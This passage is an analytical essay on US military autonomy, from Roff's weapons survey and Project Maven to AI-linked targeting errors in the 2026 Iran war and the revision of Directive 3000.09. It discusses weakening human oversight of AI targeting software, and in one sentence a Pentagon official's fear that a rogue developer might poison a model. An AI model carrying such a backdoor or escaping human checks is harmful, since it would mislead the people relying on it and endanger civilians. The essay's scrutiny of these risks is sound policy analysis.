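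The survey was also badly suited to finding teamwork. Work's idea of collaboration included software that would advise a commander, but Roff was cataloguing weapons, so planning and intelligence software was outside her scope. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Building Skynet* quotes Greg Zacharias, the Air Force's chief scientist, as expecting most of the benefits of autonomy to come from "decision aids" and other nonlethal uses. The database's main variables describe what a machine can do alone, so even a drone built to fly with a crewed helicopter would have been listed as a drone with certain abilities.

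A database of weapon types also doesn't distinguish a missile that a navy has never fired in combat from one that an army fires every week. It doesn't record the orders crews follow when they use a weapon, which can matter more than the weapon's design. The same defensive system may require the crew's approval for each shot in peacetime and fire automatically during an attack.

Some of the survey's flaws made it understate the danger. Israel was not among the five exporters, though Roff considered it a leader in autonomous weapons and worried about its exports. She also warned the ICRC meeting that militaries were likely to create autonomous weapons by combining older systems. A commander might send several semi-autonomous drones and munitions into an area to destroy its air defences without knowing which targets they would hit. The group would behave like an autonomous weapon even though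 no single machine in it was one. Her database would have missed this because it counted weapons individually. Such a group would also fit Work's description of combat teaming, so more teaming could mean fewer human decisions.

The survey supports a narrower claim than the headline. People had stopped steering many weapons long ago, and manufacturers were developing machines that would also take over the search for targets. Roff expected future weapons to get "more things and vaguer tasks". The survey did not show that the Pentagon had already handed the decision to attack to machines, except in well-known defensive systems.

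### Jamming, speed and the stock market

Tucker gave two reasons why that might change. The first was jamming. The Predator and Reaper drones that the United States used in Afghanistan faced enemies who could rarely shoot them down or cut their radio links. Newer experimental aircraft, such as Northrop Grumman's X-47B, BAE's Taranis and Dassault's nEUROn, were meant for war against countries that could do both. Roff expected a stealth drone sent against such a country's air defences to be out of contact for much of its mission, so it would have to share information with other drones when it could, and change its plan and attack when necessary.

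A military can sometimes keep the decision to attack in human hands even when a drone loses its link. If the target is a bridge, a commander can choose it before takeoff and the drone can find its own way there. This is harder with targets that move or appear only during the flight. When a mobile missile launcher switches on its radar for a few minutes, a drone without a link has to attack without human approval or let the launcher go, which may mean losing the drone. Such targets are common in attacks on air defences, so Roff's example is a good one. The drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack of 2026 suggest that she and Tucker were right about the pressure to let drones make the decision, although those were cheap machines and not stealth aircraft.

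His second reason was speed, which he explained through the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Many officers believe the side that completes the cycle faster gains an advantage. Like Breaking Defense, Tucker warned that an enemy without people in the loop could fire sooner. He added that such an enemy could hit more targets in the same time, and that America's moral stand might then "begin to look like a strategic disadvantage".

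How much time a military would save by removing the human operator depends on how long the rest of the process takes. Suppose an operator needs thirty seconds to approve a strike. If the drone takes an hour to reach its target, removing the operator shortens the process by less than 1 percent. If an incoming missile will hit in forty seconds, the same delay uses up most of the time available. The delay also grows with the number of strikes, so approving a hundred of them one at a time would take fifty minutes. Work's plan for one person to direct a whole swarm would create this bottleneck, and the easiest way to clear it is to approve targets in groups or stop requiring approval.

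Tucker quoted William Roper on where this could lead. Roper headed the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which looked for new uses for existing weapons. At a Defense One conference, he had compared future war to stock markets in which machines do the trading. "What happens when that goes to warfare?" he asked. He called it a new level of conflict and found it frightening to think what countries with fewer scruples than the United States might do.

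Roper's comparison is useful because no authority ordered trading firms to hand over to machines. They did it because slower firms lost money. But an exchange can halt trading when prices move abnormally and cancel some mistaken trades, whereas no similar authority can halt a war between two countries, and nobody can undo a missile strike. The comparison understates the danger of a fast mistake. It may also overstate the reward for speed, since a trading firm profits from tiny advantages repeated thousands of times, while a military may gain nothing from destroying the wrong target a few seconds sooner.

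Roper was worried about other countries. Tucker ended by adding that it was also scary to imagine what American leaders might do if they "woke up in a war where they were losing". He neither had nor claimed evidence that they were planning to drop their limits. He was predicting how they would behave under pressure, which a peacetime survey of weapons could not test.

### Later surveys

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose list of arms companies Roff had used, built its own dataset the following year. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) has a wider scope than her survey, covering autonomy in intelligence and in the way systems work together, as well as in movement and targeting. It also has separate sections on air defences, robotic sentries, guided munitions and loitering weapons. This makes it a better guide to where militaries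 use autonomy. But because it does not repeat Roff's survey, comparing the two would not show whether weapons had become more autonomous by her measure.

By 2024 even that map was out of date. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) said there was no known up-to-date review that covered land, air and sea together. It found rapid progress over the previous five to ten years in weapons that hunt and attack with little or no human oversight. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, also describe a rapid spread of the weapons that Roff had called a new frontier. Both support her forecast about the technology, but neither measures whether militaries were choosing to replace people rather than team them with machines.

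The amount of control people keep over these weapons still varies. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats increasingly autonomous weapons as a fact of current wars. It says that forces have generally used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision, but that these limits are loosening. Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, writes that loitering munitions usually operate with human approval, but cites reports of Ukrainian ones that attack without it in the final stage of flight. That final stage is hard to classify. A weapon that loses contact and keeps following a tank the operator already picked out is homing, much as missiles have done for decades. But if it can switch to a different tank, it is making a choice the operator used to make.

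Roff thought that asking whether a human was "in the loop" hindered clear thinking. She told Conn that people would always decide to use these weapons, since no one expects an aircraft to leave its hangar and go to war by itself. She cared whether a commander understood an attack well enough to take responsibility for it. In an April 2016 briefing paper, she and Richard Moyes of Article 36 argued that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without really understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. That person would still count as being in the loop, and a military that relied on software to recommend its targets could have thousands of people in that position without fielding any autonomous weapons.

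## From Project Maven to the Iran war, 2017–2026

By early 2017, some officials thought that collecting data to train target-recommending software would decide the next war. In March, William Roper of the Strategic Capabilities Office said at an Air Force Association event that American aircraft would spend the first day or two of a future war gathering information and attack later, once "our learning system gets smarter than [the enemy's]". Defense One's account of the talk appears in Government Executive as *The Next Big War Will Turn on AI, Says U.S. Secret-Weapons Czar*.

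Roper complained that the military used data for one mission and then lost interest in it, whereas companies such as Google stockpiled theirs to train software. He wanted networks of cheap drones and missiles that would learn together during the fighting. He said each day of flying would bring an "exponential increase in sophistication". This was optimistic, because learning systems usually gain less from each new batch of similar data, and an enemy who knows he is being studied can use decoys or keep his best radars switched off. A system that changed every day would also need testing every day, and the Defense Science Board had found months earlier that the Pentagon's testing methods were inadequate for software that learns.

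Roper called the human operator the "quarterback", the player in American football who starts each play but does not steer his teammates. He denied that the Pentagon wanted to replace human decision-making, as had every defence leader Defense One had talked to about autonomy and weapons. The comparison suits Perdix, his office's swarm of small drones, because the pilot did not have to steer each one. "You have no idea where the [drones] are going to go," he said, which he thought was awesome. But a quarterback's teammates know what he is trying to do and can see when a play has gone wrong. Roper also expected learning software to work out how to beat the enemy's defences, so the operator might be choosing among tactics that the software had devised.

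In September 2017, Tucker reported that the leaders of the Air Force, Navy, Army and Marines were converging on a plan to connect every weapon, vehicle and device they owned. The article's opening, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Future the US Military is Constructing*, compares the result to the nervous system of a giant armed octopus. Work's five building blocks had also relied on a shared network. A network on this scale would produce far more information than officers could read, so software would have to select what they saw.

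### Project Maven and the end of the Third Offset label

Robert Work had already started on that problem in April 2017, when he set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Analysts were spending their shifts watching footage in which very little happened. People labelled objects such as vehicles and buildings in thousands of images, engineers trained software on the labelled images, and the software marked similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check.

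Maven was human-machine collaboration as Work had described it, but with intelligence analysts in place of fighter pilots. It also changed what human control involved. The main concern with a weapon is who decides to fire, but Maven affected an earlier stage by influencing where analysts looked. An analyst can reject a box that the software draws around the wrong truck, but may never look at a truck it missed.

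Google worked on the early software but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of employees protested. The project later grew into the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, which combines many sources of intelligence and helps staff find targets and assign weapons to them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a formal programme of record in March 2026. Maven is now in effect the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to link the sensors and weapons of all the services, much as their chiefs wanted in 2017. Each service is still building its own version, the kind of bureaucratic trouble Elkus predicted.

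Work left in July 2017, and Defense Secretary James Mattis dropped the name "Third Offset" in the National Defense Strategy he issued the following January. Mattis kept the focus on rivalry with Russia and China and promised broad investment in autonomy and AI. The name was associated with Work and the previous administration, so his successors had little reason to keep it.

Later programmes pursued the uncrewed weapons but put less emphasis on teamwork. CSIS puts the 2027 budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones for all the services, at roughly $54 billion. That is three times what the Pentagon had planned to spend on the whole Third Offset over five years, without adjusting for inflation. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Robert Work had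 expected to win through better decisions, but the new command's approved mission, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines.

A project that Hegseth named after the Battle of Agincourt is setting up the command. In that battle, in 1415, an outnumbered English army beat the French with longbows. It is a good example of an offset, though, as Vincent points out, France went on to win the war.

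### Tucker's warning about human judgement

In 2016 Tucker had worried that machines would take decisions away from people, but by 2026 he was more worried that people would keep making the decisions and make them badly. *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, which he published in Defense One in March 2026, argued that the dispute over lethal autonomy was hiding a deeper danger. The Pentagon's rush to adopt large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might weaken its ability to tell fact from fiction.

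Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of NATO's modernisation, told Defense One that people who use AI more come to use their brains differently. He said officers therefore had to be able to criticise its output and make sure they were "not fooled by a sort of false presentation of things". Tucker found little evidence that the Pentagon was training its users to do this or even monitoring the effects. A former senior military official told him that the Pentagon had perhaps skipped such measures because it was in a hurry. The official was guessing, so this is weak evidence of neglect, but Tucker did not find anyone who could describe an existing programme.

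He relied on three pieces of research:

- A paper that he attributes to the Air Force Research Laboratory warned that language models can make their users think alike. One of its writers, the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani, told him that the models favor the likeliest answer and a step-by-step style of reasoning. This may discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. The models also remove clues about who wrote a text, which an analyst may need in order to judge it.
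- Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. They called this "cognitive surrender".
- A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot, in its default form, affected people much as evidence chosen to support their existing views would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

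All three are relevant to intelligence work, but Tucker gave no effect sizes and mentioned no tests on military staff. A trained targeting officer may check more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment, or less carefully after a twelve-hour shift. Tucker also wrote that the Wharton subjects relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. If so, training officers to spot errors would not be enough, because some would still accept answers they knew were wrong.

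An official at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Tucker that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. Anthropic also couldn't see how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that the military had used them to help plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. Anthropic was in a public fight with the Pentagon at the time and had reasons to stress the risks. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and an opponent in that fight, also worried about users depending on one tool they could not trust. He feared that a rogue developer might poison the model.

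### Whether people and AI do better together

As in chess, Work's claim holds only if the human-machine pair also beats the machine alone. The broadest test so far is a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pairs usually did better than the people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

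Adding AI tended to help when people outperformed it, probably because they could tell when to ignore it, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Pairing people with AI also worsened results on decisions, such as sorting real cases from false ones, a category that includes most of the work of choosing targets. Pairs did relatively better at creating things such as text.

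The experiments weaken Work's general claim but don't settle the military case. They date from 2020 to mid-2023, few resembled war, and none had an enemy trying to fool the software. AI has improved greatly since then, so it is now more often the stronger partner, and in the experiments people harmed the result most when the AI was stronger. A military may still want a person there to take responsibility or to refuse an unlawful order. Those are good reasons, but Work's reason was that the human-machine pair would win.

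The best-known military evidence for human-machine teaming concerns staff numbers. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, could match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This suggests that software can take over much of the searching, copying and formatting that used to fill those jobs, but it doesn't show that the smaller team would catch as many mistakes.

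If a staff had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, 20 people working without a break could give each target just under half an hour of labour, while 2,000 people could give each one 48 hours. The larger staff would spend most of that time on work that software now does in seconds, but some of it on noticing that something looked wrong. A commander could keep that protection by assigning some of the people freed by the software only to check targets. In wartime, there is a strong temptation to use them to produce more targets instead. Tucker's former official said that planners run through their prepared list after about two weeks of any war, and then the demand becomes "how fast can you generate targets?"

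### The Chinese ship and the Minab school

During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was "entirely false"; an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, and one of its sources believed that the error "almost started a war". Keating (2026) summarises CNN's account in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*.

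Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It may be, but CNN did not report how the analyst used the AI or how anyone discovered the mistake. The model may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread a correct answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always passed on claims without explaining how uncertain those claims were. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. CNN's account does show that AI contributed to a false report, and that the report got through enough human review for aircraft to take off.

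In the other case, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Keating puts the dead at more than 150, mostly children. The school stood next to a disused naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to a Guardian report quoted in ClearanceJobs' *AI is a lot like a mediocre grad student*, a Defense Intelligence Agency database still classed the school as a military facility, and nobody had updated it since at least 2016.

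The same article cites The Washington Post's finding that coordinates generated by Maven let American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CNN reported that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, created the coordinates for the school strike using outdated information. It is still unclear whether anyone checked the target against newer information, such as a recent satellite image.

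Responsibility for the strike is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports, citing American officials, that blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir maintained there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

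Outdated databases can lead to deadly targeting errors without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the databases used to check targets did not show the embassy's new address. Maven may have mattered at Minab mainly by letting the military hit so many targets at once that one bad entry was easier to miss. Even that is uncertain, because if Tucker's source is right about prepared lists, planners probably chose most of the first day's targets before the war began, when they had more time to check them.

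Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This will help if the system compares an old entry with newer evidence, but rereading the entry alone will lead to the same conclusion.

Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza is clearer evidence of poor checking. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that the soldiers in the loop often acted as a "rubber stamp" when Lavender identified people as Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

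### The revision of Directive 3000.09

None of these systems falls under the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapons. A decision-support system only recommends a target. A person then approves the strike, and a missile or aircraft carries it out. The directive's rules on testing and senior review may apply to the missile, but not to the software that recommended the target. The laws of war and the military's rules of engagement still govern the person who approves the strike, but they don't set a standard for how well the software must work.

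CSIS argues that the directive should cover this software because the important decision is now made there rather than in the drone. Its proposed definition of an autonomous weapon would include any program that can choose and attack targets without human intervention. That would cover a future Maven that ordered strikes by itself, but not Maven as the military now describes it, because a person approves each recommendation. To cover the kind of failure that may have occurred at Minab, the policy would need rules for software that only makes recommendations.

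On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September, 90 days later, and required annual reviews after that. It calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, and it holds commanders responsible for the lawful use of that AI. It also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it does not mention "human judgment", the central phrase in the existing policy. Searches in early December found no published revision, so it is not known whether the Pentagon has kept the phrase or extended the rules to decision support.

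In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations. He had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defence official told the outlet that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and wrongly said that this was the position in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter had made nearly the same mistake ten years earlier.

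The promise may also be changing in the military's targeting doctrine, the guidance on how staff choose what to strike. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relayed a Western press report on a revised version, which reportedly describes humans initiating actions under current rules and AI initiating them under human control in future systems. Sputnik is Russian state media and a poor source for this, though it also quotes a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff who confirmed that the doctrine had changed. If the summary is accurate, people using those future systems would supervise actions that AI had started, rather than ask it for help with their own.

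Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He thought Congress should put the human role into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would do some of this. It would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", so unlike the directive it would cover software that only advises. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that covered systems would have to let operators intervene and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Investigators could use such records to find out whether anyone had checked a target like the school in Minab. The committee assigned the task of ensuring that the systems work in realistic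 conditions to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.
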